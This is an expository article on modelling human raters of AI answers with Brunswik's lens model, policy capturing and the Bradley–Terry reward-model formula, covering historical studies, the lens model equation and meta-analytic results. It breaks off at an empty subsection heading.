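# Modeling human raters of AI as judges who weigh cues: lens-model methods and reward models

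## Background on judges, cues and reward models

Companies that build AI assistants pay people to compare answers. In a typical task, the rater reads a question and two answers, then marks the better answer. Nathan Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models. The user wants one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer gives the cause as Rayleigh scattering and adds that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other gives the cause as the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater picks the answer about scattering.

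The rater cannot observe quality directly. Someone who knows a little physics can check the claim about wavelengths, but everyone else has to infer quality from cues on the page, such as a technical term, some detail or a confident tone. Longer answers offer more of these cues. The RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook on the same sort of training, contains two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single plain sentence about bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room, while the other has a title, bold headings, numbered steps and a closing rule of thumb. A rater may take the length and layout of the longer answer as signs of careful work, though these are sometimes just padding.

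Psychologists have used a framework called the lens model to study judgments like this by physicians, weather forecasters, investors and personnel staff. A *judge* is a person who evaluates cases (a *rater*, when the cases are AI responses). The *criterion* is the true value the judge is trying to estimate, such as the patient's illness, tomorrow's temperature or the real quality of an answer. The judge can't observe the criterion directly and works from *cues*, the observable properties of the case. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues) describes the usual diagram, which has the criterion on the left, the judgment on the right and the cues in a column between them, like a lens through which the judge views the object. Lines connect each cue to the criterion and to the judgment. An arc from the criterion to the judgment represents accuracy, which researchers usually measure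 as the correlation between the two over many cases.

For a rater of AI answers, the cues in the middle column are correctness (as far as the rater can check it), length, confidence and layout. A line on the left shows a cue's validity, such as how strongly length goes with quality among the answers being rated. A line on the right shows how much weight the rater gives that cue. The two can differ, so a rater may rely heavily on length in a domain where long answers are no better than short ones. The cues are also correlated. A long answer is more likely to have headings and to contain more facts, so it is hard to tell from a single choice which cue produced it. People also do not always give the same judgment when they see the same case again.

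Recent data suggest that human raters of AI can be modelled as judges who weigh cues. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Participants had first reported how much they cared about attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety. Length, formatting and refusal language were not in the survey, but they were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the surveyed attributes. These associations, found among answers to the same prompt, do not prove that length itself raised the ratings, since longer answers may also have been better.

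### From perception to policy capturing

The lens model began in the study of vision. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked in Vienna and later in Berkeley, wanted to know how people perceive an object's size or distance when the eye receives only indirect evidence. A small image on the retina can come from a small object nearby or a large one far away. Colour and clarity help, but they can also mislead. Many researchers in the 1930s concentrated on illusions, but Brunswik thought it more important to study how people manage in natural surroundings. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the lens analogy came from Fritz Heider, a colleague of Brunswik's. Heider had little interest in experiments or quantification, which Brunswik contributed.

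Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, applied the lens model to clinical judgment in 1955. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe two studies by Hammond's students that illustrated the idea. In one, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The patients' scores on an IQ test served as the criterion. The median correlation between the clinicians' estimates and the IQ scores was 0.47. The correlation for the best weighted sum of the four most valid Rorschach cues was only slightly higher, at 0.479.

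Hammond then fitted a weighted sum of the cues to each clinician's estimates for half of the patients, and used it to predict the same clinician's estimates for the other half. The median correlation between prediction and estimate was 0.85, so a short equation could reproduce most of what a trained clinician did with an inkblot record. The equations also revealed differences between clinicians, some of whom relied on invalid cues or neglected valid ones.

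In the other study, clinicians judged patients' responses to surgical anaesthesia from psychological test results. The researchers had no criterion, meaning an objective outcome to compare with the judgments, so they could not measure accuracy. Hammond instead compared the equation for one judge, a medic, with the equation for another, a psychologist, to see how closely they matched. Researchers call this version of the lens model, which has cues and judgments but no criterion, the single-system design. Decades later, Hammond observed that it had become the most widely used version. For the full lens model, Hammond and colleagues published the lens model equation in 1964, which splits a judge's accuracy into parts.

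Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, concentrated on the judge's side and gave the method its standard form. The judgment J is a weighted sum of the cues X:

J = A_1 X_1 + A_2 X_2 + ... + A_k X_k

Multiple regression finds the weights A that bring the weighted sum closest to the judge's judgments. Hoffman had two judges rate the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each person. The fitted sums correlated 0.95 with one judge's ratings and 0.83 with the other's.

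The word "paramorphic" in Hoffman's title is a warning about how to read such numbers. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite because the two have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures. The formula is correct for both, so it can't show which one a sample is. Similarly, an equation may predict a judge's ratings very well without describing how the judge thinks, because a quite different process could have produced the same ratings.

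In one of Hoffman's cases, a counselling psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and described an elaborate method in which some scores counted only at the extremes and others only in pairs. Hoffman built those patterns into a model, which correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the scores correlated 0.91. Hoffman admitted that this was a sample of one. But in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, Rorer looked back on ten years of such work at several American institutions and reported that, with few exceptions, no alternative predicted judges' decisions much better than the simple linear model.

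The technique became known as *policy capturing* because it recovers the "policy" by which a judge turns cues into judgments. Researchers have applied it in fields where people repeatedly make the same kind of decision. In medicine, a Brunswik Society (2022) report lists work on how doctors manage chest pain, admit asthmatic children to hospital, and prescribe for asthma and urinary infections, and on how psychiatric nurses assess risk. In personnel research, supervisors at a private hospital recommended pay raises for employees who differed in performance, current salary and outside job offers, and the factors behind the recommendations varied a good deal among supervisors. In law, Dhami and Mumpower describe a study in which 81 British judges each decided bail for 41 hypothetical defendants who varied on nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offence and ties to the community.

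### Training an AI on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on the fact that people can usually recognise the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that such comparisons are enough to train a system. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and marked the clip that looked closer to the goal. With about an hour of this feedback, the researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which they had no ready-made measure of success.

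*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to InstructGPT, a general assistant developed at OpenAI. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that raters would prefer. In the last stage, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model from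 drifting too far from its starting point. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Assistants now also go through other kinds of training. For mathematics and similar tasks, where a program can check the result, developers reward correct results directly. The RLHF Book reserves human preferences mainly for matters of style and judgment that no program can check. Many teams also have AI models make some of the comparisons. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that the balance of human and AI comparisons behind the latest models is unknown.

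The link between scores and choices is usually a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Statisticians used it long before AI, and Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sport as the main fields for comparisons of this kind. Suppose that every answer has some positive strength, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is exp(r), where r is its score and can be any number, a line of algebra gives

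P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the difference is 1. The predicted probability that raters will prefer A is then 1/(1 + exp(-1)), which is about 0.73, or 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 lead to the same prediction, because only the difference counts. A difference of 3 would mean 95 times in 100, and equal scores would mean an even chance. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win in the same way.

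Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average penalty. The formula simplifies how people choose, and Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". When one answer is far better than the other, the formula puts the chance of a wrong choice near zero, but real raters sometimes make mistakes even in easy cases. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance of picking the better answer at 95%.

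### Reward models in the lens picture

In lens-model terms, a reward model is a statistical model of judges. Just as Hoffman's equation predicted one clinician's rating from a person's test scores, a reward model uses the text of an answer to compute a score that predicts raters' choices. Developers fit reward models mostly where no criterion is available, as in the anaesthesia study but unlike the IQ study. Two of the reasons Dhami and Mumpower list for a missing criterion describe AI answers well: there may be no definitive correct answer, or the outcome may lie in the future, as with advice on how to sleep.

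Accurate predictions therefore show that a reward model matches its raters, but not that the raters were right. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers. They add that the contractors were not the users who wrote the prompts and may have misread what those users wanted.

The InstructGPT reward model differs from Hoffman's equations in important ways. Hoffman's judges worked from a handful of named cues, and anyone could read the weights off the equation. The reward model had six billion parameters and took raw text as input, so nobody had chosen its cues in advance. It also pooled the choices of many raters, whereas Hoffman fitted a separate equation to each judge. Even so, researchers have begun to apply lens-model methods to AI systems. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), for example, uses the lens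 model to test whether language models and organizations weight the same cues in the same direction and to the same degree.

Three questions from the research on judges bear on reward models. The first is whether judges know which cues influence their judgments. Hoffman asked judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to their importance, which gives each cue's *stated weight*. He then compared these with the *captured weights*, which are estimated from the judgments themselves. The two sets agreed closely for one judge of intelligence but differed on several cues for the other. If raters of AI answers are like the second judge, what they say they value is a poor guide to what a reward model will learn from their judgments.

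Judges may also apply their weights inconsistently. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Some of the disagreement presumably came from contractors wanting different things, and some from contractors who would have judged the same comparison differently a week later, but we can't tell how much came from each using the agreement rate alone.

Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) set out the conditions under which a model of a judge will be more accurate than the judge. Replacing a judge with such a model became known as judgmental bootstrapping. The prospect is attractive for AI because a reward model might judge more accurately than the people who supplied its data. But the final stage of AI training lacks one advantage of the clinical studies, because an algorithm adjusts the AI to get higher scores from the reward model, whereas nothing adjusted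 the patients to get higher ratings from the equation.

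## How the lens model splits a judge's accuracy into parts

A rater's scores for AI answers can be inaccurate because the rater relies on the wrong cues, because the rater applies the right cues inconsistently, or because nothing on the page shows which answers are better. *Achievement* (r_a), the correlation between the judgments and the criterion, can be equally low in all three cases. The lens model equation separates these causes. It first appeared in 1964, and Ledyard Tucker rewrote it that year in the form researchers still use.

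### Two regressions on the same cues

Suppose that a rater scores 200 answers and that we somehow know the true quality of each one. We also record the cues in each answer, such as its length, its number of headings and how confident it sounds. The method, as Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, lay it out, is to fit two regressions to these data. One predicts the criterion, Y_e, from the cues. The other predicts the judgments, Y_s, from the same cues. (The letters stand for "environment" and "subject".)

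Y_e = b_e1 X_1 + b_e2 X_2 + ... + b_ek X_k + E_e

Y_s = b_s1 X_1 + b_s2 X_2 + ... + b_sk X_k + E_s

The second line is Hoffman's weighted sum with an error term added, so the b_s are the captured weights. The b_e are the weights that predict quality best. P_e and P_s are the two weighted sums, with P for "predicted". E_e and E_s are the residuals, or what the weighted sums miss.

Four correlations describe how these pieces fit together:

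- *Predictability*, R_e, is the correlation between the criterion Y_e and its prediction P_e.
- *Response consistency*, R_s, is the correlation between the judgments Y_s and their prediction P_s.
- *Matching*, G, is the correlation between the two predictions, P_e and P_s.
- *Residual agreement*, C, is the correlation between the two residuals, E_e and E_s.

To get from these to achievement, first rescale Y_e and Y_s so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between them is then the same as their covariance. Since each is a sum of two pieces, the covariance has four terms:

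r_a = cov(P_e, P_s) + cov(P_e, E_s) + cov(E_e, P_s) + cov(E_e, E_s)

The two middle terms are zero. Regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every cue it used, and P_e and P_s are only weighted sums of those cues. (This step fails if the two regressions use different cues or different cases.)

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Because Y_e has a variance of 1, the variance of P_e is R_e^2 and the variance of E_e is the remainder, 1 - R_e^2. Their standard deviations are therefore R_e and sqrt(1 - R_e^2). The same goes for the judge's side. So the first term is G R_e R_s, the last is C sqrt(1 - R_e^2) sqrt(1 - R_s^2), and together they give Tucker's equation:

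r_a = G R_e R_s + C sqrt(1 - R_e^2) sqrt(1 - R_s^2)

The derivation is algebra that holds for any two columns of numbers and any set of cues, so it requires no assumptions about how the judge thinks.

### What a low value means in a rater

A rater with low G weighs cues in a way that doesn't match how they relate to answer quality. For example, the rater might reward long answers with many headings in a set where short, plain answers are better.

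Low R_e comes from the task, or at least from the list of cues. Two answers about a drug dose may have the same length, tone and layout but differ in a single digit. A rater who sees only those cues can't tell which answer is right, and a more careful rater would do no better without a reference book.

R_s will be low if a rater favours detail on one day and brevity on the next. It will also be low if the rater steadily relies on a cue the researchers left out, or steadily follows a rule that isn't a weighted sum, so the name "consistency" is a little misleading. To find out whether a rater is unsteady, researchers have to show the rater the same answer twice.

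C reflects useful knowledge that the weighted sum leaves out. For example, a programmer might run the code in an answer, find that it crashes and mark the answer down. Length and layout would have predicted both a higher score and a better answer. Both residuals are therefore negative, and cases like this make C positive. If a rater departs from the weighted sum only on a whim, C will be close to zero.

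If a rater is perfect, meaning their scores equal the true quality, the two regressions are identical, so G and C are both 1 and R_s equals R_e. Achievement is then R_e^2 + (1 - R_e^2) = 1. If R_e is 0.70, this rater's R_s is also 0.70, so a low R_s is not always a defect.

### A worked example

For a rater with G = 0.80, R_e = 0.70, R_s = 0.75 and C = 0.10, the first term of the equation is 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.42. The second is 0.10 × 0.714 × 0.661, or about 0.05. Achievement is their sum, about 0.47, the same as the median for Hammond's clinicians with their inkblot records. This result is mediocre even though G, R_e and R_s are each at least 0.70, because the first term multiplies them together.

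The table changes one part at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Part | Starting value | r_a if the part rises by 0.10 | r_a if the part rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, G | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Predictability, R_e | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Response consistency, R_s | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Residual agreement, C | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.89 |

A small improvement in any of the four parts raises achievement by nearly the same amount. The achievement of 0.89 that a perfect C would give is out of reach in practice, because part of any rater's residual is random slips, which don't correlate with anything. Among the other three parts, perfect predictability would raise achievement the most, because predictability started lowest. Improving it means changing the task, for instance by letting raters look up sources. Perfect weights and perfect consistency are worth about the same here,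 so a team that could afford only one might as well choose the cheaper. If both were perfect, achievement would equal R_e, 0.70, which is the most a rater can reach using only a weighted sum of these cues.

### What the studies found

Karelaia and Hogarth collected the results of about fifty years of lens model research. From about 200 candidates, they kept 78 papers that reported all or nearly all of the parts. The papers covered 259 task environments, each one judgment task under one set of conditions. The average environment had 19 judges who made 88 judgments each, and there were almost 320,000 judgments in total. These counts and the averages given here are from the 2007 working paper. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), has 249 environments from 86 papers.

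Mean achievement (r_a) was 0.55, with G at 0.81, R_e at 0.79, R_s at 0.80 and C at 0.05. (Putting these averages into the equation gives 0.53 rather than 0.55, because the average of a product is not the product of the averages.) Achievement ranged widely, from -0.06 to 1.00. Across environments, it correlated more strongly with matching, G (0.77), than with R_s (0.52) or R_e (0.40).

These averages probably overstate how well an ordinary judge performs. In 186 of the environments, people practised the task over many trials, often with feedback. In the 67 without such practice, which are closer to rating AI answers, mean achievement was 0.44 and mean G was 0.70. The average for C is also uncertain, because many experimental papers did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in those cases.

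Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, excluded studies with feedback or learning because managers and physicians seldom find out how accurate they were. That left 31 studies with 49 tasks. They also objected that earlier meta-analyses had corrected at most for sampling error, the chance variation that comes with small samples. Measurement error in a judge's ratings or in the criterion makes the correlation between them too low, so the researchers corrected for that too, as well as for the information lost when a study splits a continuous variable into two categories. They left out C because earlier work had found it to be small.

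| Data | r_a | G | R_e | R_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth, all environments | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, no practice | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, sampling error only | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, all corrections | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The corrected figures need some caution. Kaufmann and colleagues lacked reliability values for some fields, so they assumed a test-retest reliability of 0.90 for education, psychology and the miscellaneous tasks. It is also unclear why the product of the three parts in the bottom row is 0.53, well above that row's achievement of 0.45. One possible reason is that the correction raises both G and R_s for random error in the judgments. In a large sample, such error adds to the judge's residual and lowers R_s but leaves G about the same, so the correction may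 count some of the error twice.

Accuracy varied considerably by field. Corrected only for sampling error, achievement was 0.22 in psychology, about 0.40 in education and medicine, and 0.50 in business. In a single study, four forecasters predicting the next day's temperature reached 0.96.

Four of the psychology studies show how the equation can help explain why judges are inaccurate. In these studies, 59 professionals predicted which patients or prisoners would become violent, or judged from polygraph records who was telling the truth. Their achievement was only 0.10. R_e was 0.80 and R_s was 0.85, so the problem doesn't seem to have been an unpredictable task or inconsistent judges. G was only 0.17, which means the professionals were applying the wrong weights. The gap between G and the other two values is probably smaller than it looks, since three of the studies had 17 to 19 cues and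 only 33 or 40 cases. With that many weights and so few cases, an equation would reach a multiple correlation of about 0.7 even on random numbers.

*The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* used the equation to explain why nurses judged risk less accurately in realistic physical simulations than from written cases. The nurses were just as consistent in both, but G was lower in the simulations because the way they used vital signs and symptoms matched less closely how those signs relate to the outcome.

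### More cues, and more expertise

Judges tend to do worse when they have many cues, and an AI answer offers a rater a great many. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, achievement fell from 0.63 with two cues to 0.51 with more than three. Mean G was 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more, while R_s hardly changed. With more cues, people seem to apply a policy about as consistently, but the policy fits the task less well.

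Achievement also varied with the task, averaging 0.66 where all the cues deserved equal weight and 0.51 where each cue deserved more weight than all the weaker ones combined. Both G and R_s were lower in the second kind of environment. Factual questions may well be of this kind, since no amount of good layout makes up for a wrong answer.

On the raw averages, experts' weights matched the environment less well than novices' did, with a G of 0.68 in the 27 environments with experts and 0.83 in the 200 with novices. But the experts also faced less predictable tasks. After allowing for differences in R_e and C, Karelaia and Hogarth found no effect of expertise on achievement or on matching, although experts applied their policies more consistently. Kaufmann and colleagues found almost the same corrected achievement for experts (0.47) and students (0.46). They warn that only one study in their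 collection gave both groups the same tasks, so most of this evidence compares the groups on different tasks.

C was much higher for experts (0.17) than for novices (0.03). This fits the idea that experts, like the programmer who runs the code, notice things that researchers leave off their lists of cues. The figures give an AI company a reason to hire experts when an answer contains errors that only experts can see, but little reason to expect them to be better than novices at discounting length or a confident tone.

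### What the parts can hide

The most serious problem is that correlations among the cues can raise G, which people often read as a measure of the judge's knowledge. Suppose quality depends only on correctness and a rater looks only at length. If length and correctness are uncorrelated among the answers, G is 0. If they correlate at 0.6, G is 0.6, even though the rater still ignores correctness. Hall and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Error Parsing*, warn that correlations among the cues can affect G more than the judge's weights do. The statistician John Castellan had made related criticisms since the 1970s. Karelaia and Hogarth saw little sign of the problem in their data, but they suggest this may be because so many of the experiments used two or three uncorrelated cues. The cues in AI answers are correlated, so a high G is weaker evidence that a rater of those answers knows what matters.

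C is also ambiguous, because it mixes omitted cues with nonlinear use of the listed cues. A rater may spot false claims that the researchers never coded. Or the rater may like longer answers up to 300 words and dislike them after that, and quality may follow the same curve. Both make C positive, but the first calls for another cue in the regression and the second for a curved term. Omitted cues seem to be common when judges have to find the cues themselves, as raters of AI answers do. Mean C was 0.13 in such environments and 0.03 where the experimenter supplied the cue values. A C of zero doesn't prove that the list is complete. If a rater favours answers that agree with his politics, and politics has nothing to do with quality, this will lower R_s without changing C.

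The regressions also assume one fixed set of weights for the whole series of judgments. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, object that people change how they use cues as they gain experience, and that the equation can't show when the change happens. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge a similar limit. For example, if a rater is impressed by headings at the start of the week but tired of them by the end, the regression will give headings a middling weight and the rater a low R_s.

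Finally, correlations ignore the size of errors. A rater who gives every answer two points too many has the same r_a as one who gives the right scores. This matters less for comparisons, where a constant shift cancels out, than for ratings on a scale. Hall and Oppenheimer had 109 people estimate the value of used cars, first from two cues and then from three, or in the reverse order. With the third cue, the average gap between people's estimates and their own fitted equations grew from $1,530 to $3,217. Yet the same people appeared more consistent when measured by correlation, as the unexplained share of their judgments fell from 0.38 to 0.28. Both results can be true if the estimates became more spread out, but the two measures would lead to different advice.

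### When there is no criterion

Karelaia and Hogarth had to discard every study that lacked a criterion, and most human preference data would be excluded for the same reason. Without a criterion, only the second regression is possible. It gives the captured weights and R_s, but r_a, G, R_e and C all require the criterion values, Y_e. We can infer very little about accuracy from an R_s of 0.90, because achievement is 0.90 if G and R_e are both 1, and 0 if G and C are both 0.

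Some prompts, such as arithmetic problems or questions of established fact, have a criterion, so researchers can calculate all the parts for them. The results may not carry over to other prompts. For example, length may correlate with quality in physics explanations but not in condolence letters, so a rater who uses the same weights for both could have a high G on the explanations and a low G on the letters.

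A second rater's judgments can also take the place of the criterion. The derivation doesn't assume that Y_e is the truth, so it also works for two people who judge the same answers. For choices between two answers, researchers need a logistic version of the equation, like the one in the study of nurses. The left-hand side becomes the agreement between the raters, and G becomes the similarity of their policies, which is what Hammond wanted to know about his medic and his psychologist. This comparison can't show whether either rater is right, because two people who both overrate length will agree with each other.

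The lens model equation can, however, help explain why two raters disagree. Suppose their scores correlate at 0.56 and C is zero. They may have identical policies and an R_s of 0.75 each, since 0.75 × 0.75 is about 0.56. Or they may both be very consistent, with an R_s of 0.97, but have policies that correlate at only 0.60. In the first case, the developer can collect more ratings and average them, provided the low R_s reflects random error. In the second, the raters want different things, and an average would describe neither of them.

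## Estimating a judge's cue weights from judgments

To find out whether two raters disagree because they want different things or because they judge inconsistently, a researcher first needs each rater's captured weights. Policy capturing estimates these weights in five steps: choose the cues and record their values, sample the cases, collect the judgments, fit a model, and test it on new cases. Much of the standard advice comes from research on organizations, including reviews by Karren and Barringer (2002) and Aiman-Smith, Scullen and Barr (2002). *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies* (Aguinis and Bradley, 2014) combines the advice from both reviews with later work.

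### Choosing and coding the cues

The researcher has to decide in advance which cues might matter. Dhami and Mumpower describe a study of British judges' bail decisions in which the researchers found nine cues by reading the literature and legal guidelines, interviewing judges and watching bail hearings. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, so they knew the value of every cue. But AI answers come as text, so someone has to turn that text into a number for each cue.

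The simplest way to measure a cue is to count it. A program can count words, headings or hedges such as "perhaps" with almost no error, but the count may be a poor measure of what the rater notices. For example, two 300-word answers can contain very different amounts of padding.

People or language models can score each answer on cues that a program can't count, such as accuracy or politeness. Random error in these scores distorts the estimated weights of other cues as well as the weight of the cue being scored. Suppose a rater's judgments depend only on accuracy, which correlates at 0.5 with length. A program counts length exactly, but only 60% of the variance in the annotators' accuracy scores reflects real differences. A regression on both cues would give accuracy a standardized weight of 0.68 and length a weight of 0.24, although the rater ignores length. Length receives weight because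 it carries information about accuracy that the noisy scores miss. Annotators may also share the raters' biases. If a language model tends to call long answers accurate, a regression that uses its scores will give accuracy some of the weight that belongs to length.

Counting and annotation cover only the cues that somebody thought of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) discover cues from the answers themselves. For each pair of answers, they subtract one answer's embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from a few features. The network has 32 features for each dataset, but on average only four are active for each pair. This restriction makes a feature more likely to correspond to something a person could name, such as the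 use of emojis.

To name a feature, a language model reads five pairs of answers in which the feature is strong and describes how the answers in each pair differ. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the description if the results correlate significantly with the feature's values. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 would pass, so some descriptions may fit their features loosely. The researchers treat the descriptions as a starting point and advise reading examples. They also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because embeddings probably do not encode whether an answer is right. The method is therefore weakest on correctness, the cue many developers care about most.

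Features that people can name also predict choices less well. Prediction is often measured by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The autoencoder features averaged 0.672, while a reward model trained on the same kind of data reached 0.766. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, found a steeper trade-off when they compared several methods on the choices of AI judges. With a sparse autoencoder, 18 of 32 features had descriptions that passed a similar check. With principal component analysis, an older technique that finds the main directions of variation, only four did. Both methods had an AUC between 0.61 and 0.67. Features from a network that had learned to predict the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of them had a description that passed.

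### Sampling the cases

One approach is to construct cases in which the cues are independent. Aguinis and Bradley describe a study in which Skarlicki and Turner varied five features of job applicants at two levels each, which makes 32 possible applicants, and asked people to rate all 32. When every combination appears equally often, no cue correlates with any other, so the regression can separate their effects.

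Brunswik wanted researchers to use *representative design* instead. This means sampling cases from the population they want to draw conclusions about, so that the cues keep their natural ranges and correlations. Hammond argued that researchers already follow this logic when they sample people. In one of his studies, 21 highway engineers judged the safety of 40 highways from ten cues, such as lane width. The researchers took eight of the cues from highway department records and measured the other two from videotapes.

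Estimating a judge's weights from a representative sample takes many judgments. *Representative and Efficient Designs* (McClelland, 1999) illustrates this with an admissions committee that weighs test scores against grades. An applicant who is strong on both gets a high rating under any weights, so the researcher can't learn from the rating which matters more. The most informative applicants would have a perfect test score and a grade average of zero, or the reverse. But such applicants are absurd, and experts who see them may stop taking the task seriously. *On the Creation of Acceptable Conjoint Analysis Experimental Designs* (Steckel, DeSarbo and Mahajan, 1991) raises the same problem for market research. With AI answers, researchers can learn much more about a rater's weights by pairing a short accurate answer with a long inaccurate one than by pairing a long accurate answer with a short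 inaccurate one, and pairs of the first kind do occur.

The evidence on how much the choice of design matters is mixed. In *The importance of representative design in judgment tasks* (2002), 40 recruiters judged either 60 real resumes or profiles that summarized them. With the profiles, recruiters used the cues differently and agreed with each other more, and the models explained more of the variance. The artificial task therefore overstated how much recruiters agree and how well the models fit their judgments of real resumes. But Green, Helsen and Shandler (1988), in *Conjoint Internal Validity Under Alternative Profile Presentations*, found that weights estimated in the wrong cue environment predicted new cases as well as weights from the right one. The two results are compatible because different sets of weights can make similar predictions. A researcher who only wants to predict choices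 can worry less about the design than one who wants to interpret the weights.

Most researchers have constructed their cases. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage selected and coded 143 studies for a review (*Studies Reviewed in Part II*), and Dhami and Mumpower report that few of the studies reviewed had used representative design. Hammond admitted that he had not always used it either, because he thought it would isolate him from other psychologists.

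McClelland suggests adding some extreme but plausible cases to a smaller representative sample. The analysis can then weight each case by how common it is. For AI answers, this would mean starting with ordinary pairs and adding pairs in which the longer answer is less accurate.

The developer also controls how much the answers differ. If both answers in every pair have headings, researchers can't estimate a weight for headings from the choices. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose participants received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to respond. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and these answers differed more in content. So researchers can't estimate the same weights from both datasets,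 even if the participants have identical preferences.

### Collecting the judgments

Aguinis and Bradley relay the advice to use at least five cases per cue, preferably more, and to have each person finish in one session. The bail study shows how hard this is with busy professionals. Of its 41 cases, seven were duplicates to check consistency and seven were for testing the model. That left 27 for fitting, or three per cue, which is so few that a regression could fit well by chance.

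Repeating four or five cases is usually enough for a rough check that a judge is consistent, and it adds little work. But Zhu and co-authors (2021) found that only 164 of 955 policy-capturing studies reported test-retest reliability. In the bail study, the judges ranked the cues by importance only after making their decisions. If they had ranked the cues first, they might have tried to make their decisions match their rankings. When judges compare pairs of AI answers, the researcher should also randomize which answer appears first, because a habit of picking the first one could look like a preference for some cue.

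### Fitting the model

For ratings, the model is the regression of judgments on cues that gives the judge's side of the lens model. For comparisons, the researcher can start from the Bradley–Terry formula and replace each answer's score with a weighted sum of its cues. If d_1 is the difference between answers A and B on the first cue, d_2 the difference on the second, and so on, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + ... + b_k d_k)))

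This is a logistic regression on cue differences. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty cancels out. The prompt can still change how much a cue matters, but modeling that would require extra terms. Researchers often divide each difference by its standard deviation. A weight of 0.3 on length then means that if one answer is longer by one standard deviation and the two are equal on the other cues, the judge will choose the longer one with odds of exp(0.3), or 1.35 to 1, which is about 57 times in 100.

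Detecting a weight of 0.3 takes about 180 comparisons if the estimate must be two standard errors from zero. Each comparison adds p(1 - p)d^2 to the information about a weight, where p is the chance that the rater picks A and d is the standardized difference between the two responses on that cue. If choices are close to even, p(1 - p) is about 1/4. The average d^2 is 1, so n comparisons provide information of about n/4. The standard error is one over the square root of this, or 2/sqrt(n), which reaches the required 0.15 at about 180 comparisons. If the cue correlates at 0.7 with another cue in the model, only 1 - 0.7^2, or 51%, of its variance is not shared with that cue, and the number of comparisons needed rises to about 350.

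A cautious researcher would collect more than 180 comparisons, because if the true weight is 0.3, the estimate will fall short of two standard errors in about half of all samples of that size. Reaching two standard errors in 80% of samples takes about 360 comparisons, or about 700 with the correlated cue. Comparisons with an obvious winner also provide less information. When p is 0.9, p(1 - p) is only 0.09, and the basic requirement rises from 180 comparisons to about 490. McClelland's advice to use extreme cases therefore has a limit when judges compare pairs, since a pair provides almost no information if everyone picks the same answer. The six comparisons from a ranking of four answers also provide less information than six independent ones.

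#### One rater or many

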